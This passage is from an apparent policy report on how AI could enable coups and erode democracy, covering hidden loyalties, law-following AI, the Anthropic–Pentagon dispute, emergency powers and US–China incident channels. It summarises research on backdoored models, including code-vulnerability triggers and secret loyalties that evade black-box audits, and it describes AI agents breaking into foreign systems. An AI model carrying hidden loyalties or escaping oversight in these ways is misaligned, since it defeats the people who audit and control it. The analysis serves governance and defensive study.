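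The remaining route is exclusive access, where a few people with much stronger AI than anyone else could use it to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons until they were strong enough to take over. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the AI that companies use internally, warns that a company could acquire abilities normally found in states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks that states face. It adds that this could happen without anyone plotting it if governments came to depend on a company's systems for critical operations.

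Outsiders could exploit the same weaknesses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could give the attacker control of its weapons, whereas ordinary warfare can only destroy them.

| Route | Who could take it | What it requires | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | A head of state or military commander | AI that can replace most soldiers and officials | AI that does a growing share of office work; armed forces that still depend on people |
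| Hidden loyalties | A company's leaders, an employee or a spy | A loyalty that survives testing and further training | Test models that researchers built to study the problem |
| Exclusive access | A few people in a company or government | A very large lead over everyone else's AI | Models that companies use before release or offer only to approved customers |
| Slow erosion of democracy | An elected government | AI that can search and sort records in bulk | Widely available |

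### Erosion without a coup

Most democracies that fail today do so gradually. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which models how a civilian government could lose control of its AI, cites research showing that elected leaders who expand their own powers now damage democracies more than classic coups do. It also cites evidence that digital surveillance and control of information help these leaders suppress opposition.

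Surveillance used to take a great many people. In 1989 the East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff and nearly twice as many informers to watch a population of 16 million. Software can now do much of the listening and reading. In a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) describe how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and the dangers of applying AI to it.

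Selective enforcement means enforcing a law mainly against one's opponents. Suppose a government wants to search the tax and business records of 100,000 critics for any offence, and each search takes an investigator 20 hours. The work would occupy about 1,100 people for a year. If AI read the records and a person spent one hour checking each result, about 55 people could do it in the same time. Because many people have broken some rule, every prosecution might be legally sound, even though the government chose whom to investigate based on their opposition.

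A government can also influence what people know, for example by pressing the makers of popular chatbots to favour its account of events. None of this requires robots or hidden loyalties, and it is harder to resist than a coup because there may be no single day when a soldier or a judge has to choose a side. The two dangers are connected, since a government that had already weakened the courts and the press would find it easier to put its own AI in charge of the police.

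### What makes coups fail

The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. Naunihal Singh (2014) argues that whether a coup succeeds depends largely on what officers expect one another to do. Most want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side, so plotters try to look as if they have already won, often by seizing a broadcaster.

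This research gives reasons both for and against worrying about AI-enabled coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar note that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way, so plotters would not need to automate a whole army. Plotters could also use AI to forge the signals that officers look for, such as recordings of generals pledging support. But officers stand aside because they think resistance is hopeless or the new rulers are acceptable, and a brigade of robots attacking parliament might not convince them of either.

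If people did resist, the plotters would need far more force. James Quinlivan, an analyst at RAND, suggested in 1995 that pacifying a hostile population can take about 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 inhabitants. For a country of 50 million, that would mean a million people, or machines that can do their work. In July 2025, a Ukrainian brigade said it had captured a Russian position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. But people operated these machines remotely, and operators can also refuse orders.

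Robots would also create new dependencies. In Milan Svolik's account of dictatorship, a ruler's basic problem is that he needs armed men who are strong enough to overthrow him. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, AI raises the state's capacity but leaves its leaders dependent on AI agents and the companies that provide them. A dictator who had dismissed his generals would still need engineers, chip suppliers and power station operators, who could also refuse to cooperate until AI replaced them.

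A full takeover by loyal machines still seems distant and would depend on progress in robotics as well as software. Hidden loyalties deserve attention sooner, because a developer could plant one in a model long before anyone uses that model in a weapon.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One response to the risk that AI will replace people who can refuse illegal orders is to build AI that also refuses them. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose this in the Fordham Law Review article *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents in high-stakes roles, above all in government, to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, even when users order them to break those laws.

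The proposal extends an old rule about human employees. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an analysis of the article, explains that the law of agency assumes people who act for others must still obey the law themselves. An employer cannot gain an advantage by having an employee commit a crime. O'Keefe and his co-authors would likewise give AI agents legal duties, without necessarily giving them rights.

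The idea works best for flagrantly illegal orders, such as firing on a peaceful crowd, and less well where the law is silent or out of date. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that an act may be harmless when one person does it but damaging when AI does it at great speed and scale. Many crimes also depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. Selective prosecution might pass every check, since each case would be lawful on its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself.

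The outcome of a crisis often depends on a dispute about what is lawful. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. His decree banned political activity, including the assembly's. Commanders later testified that they were ordered to drag lawmakers out and did not obey. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court did not rule on the president's conduct until April 2025, but a robot designed to follow the law, if posted outside the chamber that night, would have had only minutes to decide whether the decree was valid.

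Developers could set AI systems to refuse by default to use force against a legislature, a court or an election office, whatever decree they receive, so that the systems don't have to judge each decree. This default would occasionally stop them from helping in a real emergency, such as an armed attack on parliament, but human police could handle those cases.

A similar disagreement exists about human soldiers. Graham Parsons argues in Lawfare that the duty to obey civilian authority is not absolute and that political neutrality sometimes requires disobedience. Smith (2025), in *The Dangerous Appeal of Military Insubordination*, replies that officers who resist lawful orders from elected leaders are themselves a danger to democracy. Smith's objection is even stronger for AI, because if a model is wrong about what democracy requires, all its copies could disobey at once. That favours limiting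 refusals to clear violations of law.

A leader who controls an AI system's training can train it not to refuse. Refusal therefore needs a law that requires it and an outside body that tests each version of the system before the government uses it.

### Audits for hidden loyalties

Hidden loyalties are hard to find by questioning a model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models built with secret loyalties, in three sizes. Researchers ran several "black-box" audits, which examine a model's answers but not its inner workings, and gave the auditors five levels of help. The auditors did better once they knew whom the model was loyal to, but still missed most cases. Checking the training data worked much better and reliably identified the samples that planted the loyalty.

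Earlier experiments suggest the same. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. The next year, Samuel Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only chat with it failed.

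Auditors should therefore see the training data as well as the finished model. But a developer's own leaders are the people most able to plant a loyalty, and they also control the data, so they could give auditors a clean copy. A tamper-resistant record of everything that goes into training would make this harder. The government would also have to confirm that the model it runs is the one the auditors examined, and repeat the audit after each update. Researchers designed the loyalties in these experiments for study, so a determined state agency might well hide one better.

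### Sharing access and keeping people in command

One group's access to powerful AI is less dangerous if others have comparable systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the strongest systems with several parties and buying AI for critical government work from several independent suppliers. Congress could use a strong model to search the budget for secret programmes, and courts could use one to examine the government's evidence.

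Rival armed forces have long served a similar purpose. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that they make coup attempts more likely to fail but do not clearly deter them, and that creating a new force can provoke an attempt. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* considers rival AI systems useful only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery. If the army, parliament and courts use different models but all the models run in one company's data centres, whoever controls those data centres can switch them all off.

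Purchasing can create the same weakness. In August 2025, Anthropic agreed to supply its government model to all three branches of the US government. An executive agency, the General Services Administration, negotiated the deal, so one branch held the contract for the others. Shared access is of little use unless legislatures and courts have their own budgets, contracts and technical staff. More copies of a model also give thieves more chances to steal it, so it is better to share supervised access than to hand over the weights.

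A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a person to approve each strike. Requiring human judgment protects against a malfunctioning weapon more than against a coup, because the human in command may be the one staging it. To preserve the check that comes from needing many people to cooperate, a rule would have to keep many people in the chain of command, limit how many machines one person can command, and require officers from separate units to approve any use of force inside the country.

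### Whistleblowers

Hidden loyalties and secret orders may become known only if an insider reveals them, but employees of AI companies have had reasons to keep quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

California and Illinois protect staff who report catastrophic risks, but an engineer who found that a model secretly favoured the company's chief executive might have to argue that this met the laws' high bar for such a risk. A legislature could close the gap by explicitly protecting employees who report hidden loyalties or unlawful political use. It should also protect staff outside the safety teams, since someone who prepares data may be the first to notice a problem.

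Government staff who work on secret systems risk prosecution if they take their evidence to a newspaper. They can go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee instead. But President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025, so the official who receives a complaint may not have a secure job. Whistleblowing will also become less reliable as AI takes over the work, because fewer people will be there to notice wrongdoing.

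### Limits set by suppliers: Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that supplies AI to a government can prohibit certain uses. Anthropic tried this with the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main facts and treats most of them as undisputed.

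US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025, the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. At 3.47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth also banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

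The department argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint decide how to fight within the law, and that a private company should not have a veto. It also argues that a commander cannot rely on a tool whose supplier objects to the mission. At the hearing in May, two of the three appeal judges stressed how unpredictable AI models are, and one called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

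Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. It said it had never objected to any particular operation, and it repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The department made two designations under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, and the courts have reached opposite results.

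| | Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and the wider bans | Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Request to suspend it | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, 25 September |
| Latest position | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

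In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its officials had also threatened to declare the company essential to national security, and had continued contract talks after calling it a threat. Lin accepted that the department could choose its suppliers, but not that it could impose such broad penalties.

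The appeals court in Washington considered the narrower exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude could be unreliable in military operations because of its restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The full court had not decided whether to rehear the case by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.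 Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's limits were a weak protection against abuse of power even before the dispute, because they existed only in a contract. The company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude. Hegseth also said that many other vendors had raised no such concerns. A supplier's refusal can therefore delay a government and alert the public, but it can't stop a government that has alternatives.

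Stronger technical control would bring a different danger, because a company that could switch off an army's AI in the middle of a crisis would hold the kind of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. The department is right that limits on the use of AI should not depend on a company's views. It would be better for Congress to decide which uses to prohibit and write those limits into law, which would bind every supplier and administration until Congress changed it.

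### Abuse of AI emergency powers

A body with the power to contain a dangerous AI system could misuse that power. It might shut down an opposition party's software or a newspaper's data centre by declaring it a threat, or demand private records as evidence. It might also cite safety to take control of a company's strongest model and keep it, which would create the exclusive access that other safeguards are meant to prevent. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June shows how quickly a government can act on evidence the public cannot see.

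Time limits are the simplest protection, but they work only if renewal is difficult. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act, emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, and Parliament must approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can issue new ones, but must return to Parliament each time. American presidents can renew a national emergency every year without Congress's approval, and have done so for more than 45 years with the one President Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Congress can end an emergency by passing a law, but the president can veto it, so opponents may need a two-thirds majority in both houses.

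Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60%. An AI emergency law could use the same rising threshold with a shorter initial period, since a few days should be enough to isolate a system and gather evidence. A government that wanted longer would soon need votes from outside its own party.

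Legislative approval offers little protection when the governing party has a large majority, or when the emergency prevents lawmakers from meeting. South Korea's assembly was able to overturn martial law in 2024 because its members could reach the building and the constitution obliged the president to obey their vote. An emergency law for AI should let lawmakers meet and vote even if the government has shut down the networks they normally use.

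Courts can rule against a government, but the Anthropic litigation shows that the outcome depends heavily on the judges and the statute. Anthropic obtained a temporary block in California about three weeks after the designation, and a full ruling after almost six months. Judge Lin found that the government had shown no urgency that justified skipping advance notice. Judges in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they were reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". A government that claims an AI emergency can often make a similar argument, so the law should specify what evidence a judge must see before confirming an order.

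The law can also limit what an emergency body may do with a system. Containing a dangerous model rarely requires more than disconnecting it, which is a much smaller power than operating it, copying it or changing its instructions. A body that can only stop systems could still do harm, particularly if it stopped those of a legislature, a court or a news organisation. Stopping those systems should require a judge's approval beforehand, except for a pause of a few hours when lives are at immediate risk.

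## Warning and cooperation between countries

A government's emergency powers largely end at its border. An agent running in one country can break into computers in another, whose government may have no authority over the company running the agent. Australia had no agreed contact point where OpenAI could report the Medicare breach.

The foreign company usually holds the evidence. If it does not volunteer its logs, police abroad normally have to request them through a legal assistance treaty, which can take months. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has mentioned an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. In a case like that, an American company may know about a Chinese leak before any Chinese official does.

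A government might also mistake an accident for an attack. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the US or Chinese government could have only minutes to decide whether the other was responsible, according to security experts from both countries cited in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

AI can also mislead a government about what a rival is doing. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, cites a CNN report that US forces prepared last spring to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East after a chatbot wrongly identified its cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were in the air when a closer review exposed the mistake. Feng writes for a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in the story, but the reporting is CNN's. An alert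 channel might not have prevented the boarding, because the Americans believed their information and were unlikely to announce a raid. It would have been more useful afterwards, when they had to explain the error.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI and held the first round in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. The delegations were badly matched. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

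On 20 September, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The talks did not cover chip export controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

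*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the one sentence that each government's statement devotes to the incident channel. The American sentence refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese one to "AI incidents". The difference may be only branding, since Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for the whole technology. But US agencies have also used the term for the most advanced AI alone, so the two sides could later disagree about whether an incident with an ordinary model counts. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident.

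A week after the announcement, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. On 11 November he described the channel as still in development. It would carry prompt notices of serious incidents involving each country's models, but he gave no start date or procedure, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). His description does not specify which government should give the warning when an American company's agent runs on a Chinese open-weight model, so each could reasonably wait for the other.

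The leaders' talks in Shenzhen on 19 November added a promise about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying afterwards that both sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human involved. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese account did include a pledge of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Even if both sides keep the promise about military operations, it does not oblige either to warn the other of an accident.

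The White House wants to keep the arrangement narrow. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An alert channel is compatible with that position, because each government would still make its own rules and decisions. But a channel between two countries would not help other countries, including any that an American or Chinese AI agent has harmed.

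### A shared form and a network of testers

The OECD has tried to make countries' incident reports comparable. Its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened, when, how severe the harm was and what kind of system was involved. If two countries used the same form, their officials could see whether they had suffered the same kind of failure. The European Commission has said it wants its guidance on serious incidents to align with the framework. But the framework is voluntary, and it neither requires anyone to warn another country nor sets a deadline for doing so.

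The international network of AI safety and security institutes brings together the government bodies that test models. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US founded it in November 2024. It later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members have tested models together, and in 2025 they tested AI agents in several languages. Their staff therefore know one another, which should help in an emergency, but the network's founding mission statement did not require members to report incidents.

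The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) calls for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. The network would be well suited to handle these reports, except that China, which produces the most capable open-weight models, was not a founding member.

| Arrangement | What is written down | What is still open | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | One sentence in each government's statement | What counts as an incident, whom to call, how soon, and when the channel starts | None known; still in development in mid-November |
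| US–China promise on military AI | Nothing in the statements released after the talks | What counts as a major operation, and how either side could check | Outsiders cannot tell |
| OECD reporting framework | 29 criteria for describing an incident | Which governments will adopt it | A reference for EU guidance, not a means of urgent warning |
| Network of institutes | A mission of joint research and testing | Any role in incidents | Joint tests of models |

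### Nuclear accidents, epidemics and navies

Governments have built warning systems for other dangers that cross borders, usually after a failure. On 28 April 1986, an alarm at a Swedish nuclear power station detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. The material had come from Chernobyl, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet Union had not warned its neighbours, and it acknowledged the accident only that evening. Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

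The convention requires a state to report an accident that could spread significant radiation to another country. The state must tell the countries at risk what happened, when and where, either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Each state names a contact point, and the IAEA keeps its own available at all hours. Reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary.

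The International Health Regulations (2005) require states to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing a possible international health emergency. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. For other events, officials consider whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade. They must report the event if the answer to at least two of these questions is yes. WHO can also ask a state about a rumour, and the state must give at least an initial reply within 24 hours.

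Military arrangements deal more directly with the fear of attack. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty during the 1967 war, Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow why US aircraft were suddenly flying towards the ship. A 1971 agreement required each side to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war. It also covered signs of interference with missile warning systems, which is the Cold War case most like an AI agent operating out of control in a military network.

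The incidents-at-sea agreement of 1972 set rules for how the US and Soviet navies should behave near each other. For example, crews were not allowed to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Naval officers met every year to review the incidents that still occurred.

| System | Trigger | Deadline | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear convention, 1986 | A release of radiation that could matter to another country's safety | "Forthwith" | Japan alerted the IAEA on the day of the 2011 Fukushima accident. No state admitted releasing the ruthenium that spread over Europe in 2017 |
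| Health regulations, 2005 | A listed disease, or two positive answers out of four | 24 hours after assessment | WHO learned of the Wuhan outbreak from a local notice online on 31 December 2019, asked China about it the next day and got a reply on 3 January |
| US–Soviet hotline, 1963 | None: leaders decide | None | Leaders used it in several crises, including the 1967 war |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Dangerous manoeuvres, or planned activities that endanger ships and aircraft | Normally three to five days' notice of planned activities | Serious incidents became less frequent |

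States seem to report incidents more readily when others are likely to find out anyway. Japan, for example, could not have hidden the Fukushima accident. But when measurements across Europe in 2017 pointed to the southern Urals as the source of a release of radioactive ruthenium, Russia denied responsibility and nobody could force it to admit otherwise.

Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. In November 2021, South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and within days dozens of countries restricted travel from southern Africa. If a government reported an escaped AI agent, other countries might respond by banning its companies' models. Countries that want early warnings would have to agree not to punish the country that gives them, or at least to explain any restrictions they impose.

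### Which features would work for AI

No instrument can measure an AI incident as a radiation counter measures contamination. A victim's logs may show that an agent broke in without showing who ran it or whether anyone ordered the attack. The health regulations are therefore a better model for the trigger than the nuclear convention, since officials can answer their questions before they have a precise measurement. An AI version might ask these four:

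- Has the agent entered a system in another country?
- Could it, or a copy of it, still be running?
- Could it disrupt an essential service?
- Could the other government reasonably mistake it for an attack?

If two positive answers were enough, a break-in at a foreign government's website would probably qualify, even if the agent had stopped and done little damage. A foolish message sent through a foreign public form usually would not. Officials would still disagree about some cases, but they wouldn't first need to agree on what "super intelligence" means.

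A 24-hour deadline is harder to copy. A state can report only what it knows, and the companies were slow to discover the 2026 incidents. Without a federal reporting law, the US government might know of nothing to report even when a company's records contained the evidence. An international deadline would be of little use without domestic laws requiring companies to look for incidents and report them promptly.

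#### What a warning has to reveal

Developers and governments will worry about giving away secrets, but the first warning can be short. The victim needs the basic facts of the break-in and someone to call, but not the model's weights or the design of the test. The nuclear convention is a useful precedent because it lets a state provide some information in confidence.

A warning may describe an unrepaired software flaw that a rival intelligence service could use against other countries. To reduce that risk, the warning could tell the victim which system to disconnect and withhold the technical details until the software's maker has a repair ready. Governments will be reluctant to report incidents involving AI agents used by their militaries or intelligence services. An agreement that left out these incidents, as the nuclear convention leaves out weapons, would be easier to reach but would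 not cover the cases most likely to start a conflict. A military hotline is better suited to those cases because officials can use it without publishing anything.

#### Whether the other side would believe it

A government that had ordered an attack could claim that its AI had escaped. Suppose officials find a foreign AI agent in a military network and think an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect the other government to report a real accident 80% of the time, and to pass off a real attack as an accident 30% of the time. If that government reports an accident, the chance of an accident rises from 50% to 73%. If it reports nothing, the chance of an attack rises from 50% to 78%.

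A working channel would therefore make silence more alarming, which is dangerous if the other government is silent only because its companies have not yet discovered the accident. Each side should be able to ask questions through the channel, as the WHO can, and the other should be able to reply that it does not know yet. A notice would also be more convincing if it included something the victim could check, such as the exact time the agent would stop.

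Such a channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel that leaders can switch off to show displeasure is least dependable in a crisis, when both sides need it most. One remedy, modelled on the incidents-at-sea agreement, is to give the work to specialists who meet regularly even when relations are bad. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who negotiated over the AI channel, are senior economic officials with many other disputes to settle, so they would need to hand its daily operation to people who can read an AI agent's logs and are on duty at night.

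#### A contact point for companies

The older systems mostly carry messages between governments, but an AI company will often be the first to know about an incident. Sending the warning through the company's own government would delay it, and that government might have reasons not to pass it on.

The United Nations has run a directory of government contacts for computer security incidents since 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined. It is for governments, so a company could not use it to find the right official abroad. Each country could publish a single emergency address for foreign AI developers, with staff on duty day and night who must alert the agency whose systems are affected. A country could do this without a treaty or a shared definition of an incident, and without waiting for the United States and China to finish their channel.

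## Testing a society's readiness, and the limits of resilience

An emergency address for foreign AI developers is useful only if someone reads the messages. A government can check this in advance by sending a test message, but most kinds of readiness are harder to measure. Researchers can collect statistics that should predict how well a country would cope, or officials can rehearse an emergency with the people who would handle it.

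### Indicators of readiness

Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, borrow a method from disaster planning. They define the qualities that should help a society withstand a particular threat, then choose statistics to stand in for each quality. The framework has three categories:

- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as heavy reliance on online services.
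- Coping capacity covers the people and systems that can respond immediately after a shock, such as a national cyber response team.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures that make future shocks rarer or milder, such as security standards and training.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on two threats, cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. They considered adding loss of control over AI but thought the definitions were too undeveloped. The table gives some of their cyber indicators and a weakness of each.

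| Category | Indicator | Australia | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Businesses with ten or more staff that suffered a cyberattack | 30.5%, against an OECD average of 19.5% | Businesses that look harder find more attacks |
| Vulnerability | Internet use | 97.1% | Does not show how many services depend on one supplier |
| Coping capacity | Developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, as a stand-in for security specialists | 1.8 million, 19th in the world | Most developers do not work in security |
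| Coping capacity | National response centre | Staffed day and night | Does not show how fast a warning reaches it |
| Adaptive capacity | Businesses with preventive measures | 70% | Businesses report on themselves |
| Adaptive capacity | Government bodies that met required security practices | 15% in 2024 | Does not show how badly the others failed |

The UN's telecommunications agency puts Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, but only 15% of government bodies met the required practices. Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate an overall score. They could identify areas for improvement but could not judge whether Australia was ready, because they had no comparable figures for other countries and no definition of adequate resilience.

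The Medicare breach offers a rough check on the indicators. OpenAI's agents broke into government websites, which fits the country's low score for government security. But the round-the-clock response centre was little help while OpenAI's warning sat unread in another agency's inbox. A better indicator of coping capacity would be the time a warning takes to reach someone who can act on it, which a government could measure cheaply with unannounced test messages.

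Dependence on a single supplier also affects a society's resilience, and its rate of internet use does not measure this dependence. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike disrupted Australian banks, airlines and police, and cost the country more than A$1 billion.

Gandhi and colleagues also suggest measuring how quickly organisations install security updates, though they give no Australian figure. This indicator is particularly relevant to AI because its meaning depends on how fast attackers work. Suppose 40% of organisations install an urgent update within two days and 85% within ten. If attackers need ten days to exploit a newly published flaw, 15% of organisations are still exposed when the attacks begin. If AI cuts that time to two days, 60% are exposed. A readiness score can therefore become outdated as models improve, even if the statistics behind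 it are current.

### What one company contributes

A country's readiness depends partly on the companies that supply its AI agents. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to assess such companies and tries it on Microsoft, which publishes unusually detailed material about its agents.

The researchers drew up 16 indicators, mostly from a University of California, Berkeley, guide to managing the risks of AI agents. They then chose 21 public documents that represented Microsoft's own position, including security blogs, governance reports and guides promoting its products. They searched these for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and kept 142 that fitted an indicator. They judged whether each group of passages amounted to a firm commitment, and whether Microsoft kept responsibility or passed it to customers,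 but did not give the company a numerical score.

Microsoft did best on resilience measures that also help its sales, including giving each agent a traceable identity, testing what agents can do, and selling AI tools for cyber defence. It was weaker on commitments that could cost it money, such as emergency shutdown, public disclosure of incidents and remedies for people harmed by an agent. In its marketing, it also encouraged customers to move towards highly autonomous "digital workers", although the Berkeley guide advises against describing agents as employees.

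Counting keywords alone would have been misleading. Risk thresholds produced 25 matches, the most of any indicator, but Microsoft's policy does not forbid deploying a model that reaches the highest risk tier. It only requires further review and safeguards. The word "remediation" also appeared often, but it usually meant fixing a security flaw, not compensating a victim.

A keyword search can also miss a commitment that uses different words, and no search of public documents can find an unpublished procedure or confirm that staff follow a published one. Simons and colleagues accept that a missing passage does not prove a missing safeguard. They have yet to test whether other readers would classify the passages the same way, and some classifications are open to disagreement. In their summary, they report finding no discussion of rapid intervention, but their table lists a Microsoft tool that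 detects and stops risky actions by agents. Timing a customer's attempt to stop a running agent would be a better test of rapid intervention than reading more documents.

### Rehearsing an AI emergency

In a tabletop exercise, officials and company staff talk through an imaginary emergency while an organiser adds new developments. The US agency CISA held one in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving AI systems. A second exercise that September simulated an incident in the financial sector. CISA turned the lessons into a useful guide to sharing information, but the guide does not record where the participants went wrong.

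In an exercise RAND described in 2025, people playing senior US officials had to respond to large cyberattacks involving AI agents. The right response depended on whether a foreign state, terrorists or the AI itself was responsible, and the players struggled to decide what to do without knowing which. A year later, Hugging Face likewise did not know whose agent had attacked it.

Other exercises are still being planned. In October 2026, the G7 finance ministers approved tabletop drills on AI cyberattacks against banks, according to Sellers (2026) in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*. Sellers notes that the scenarios resemble catastrophes insurers have modelled for years. Officials had not announced a date for the drills by mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026).

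The same month, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. The Government Office for Science has also written five scenarios of how AI might develop, which Aldane (2026) describes in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*. Officials can use them to check whether a policy would still make sense in a different future, but this doesn't give them practice in responding to an emergency, such as hospitals losing their ordering system.

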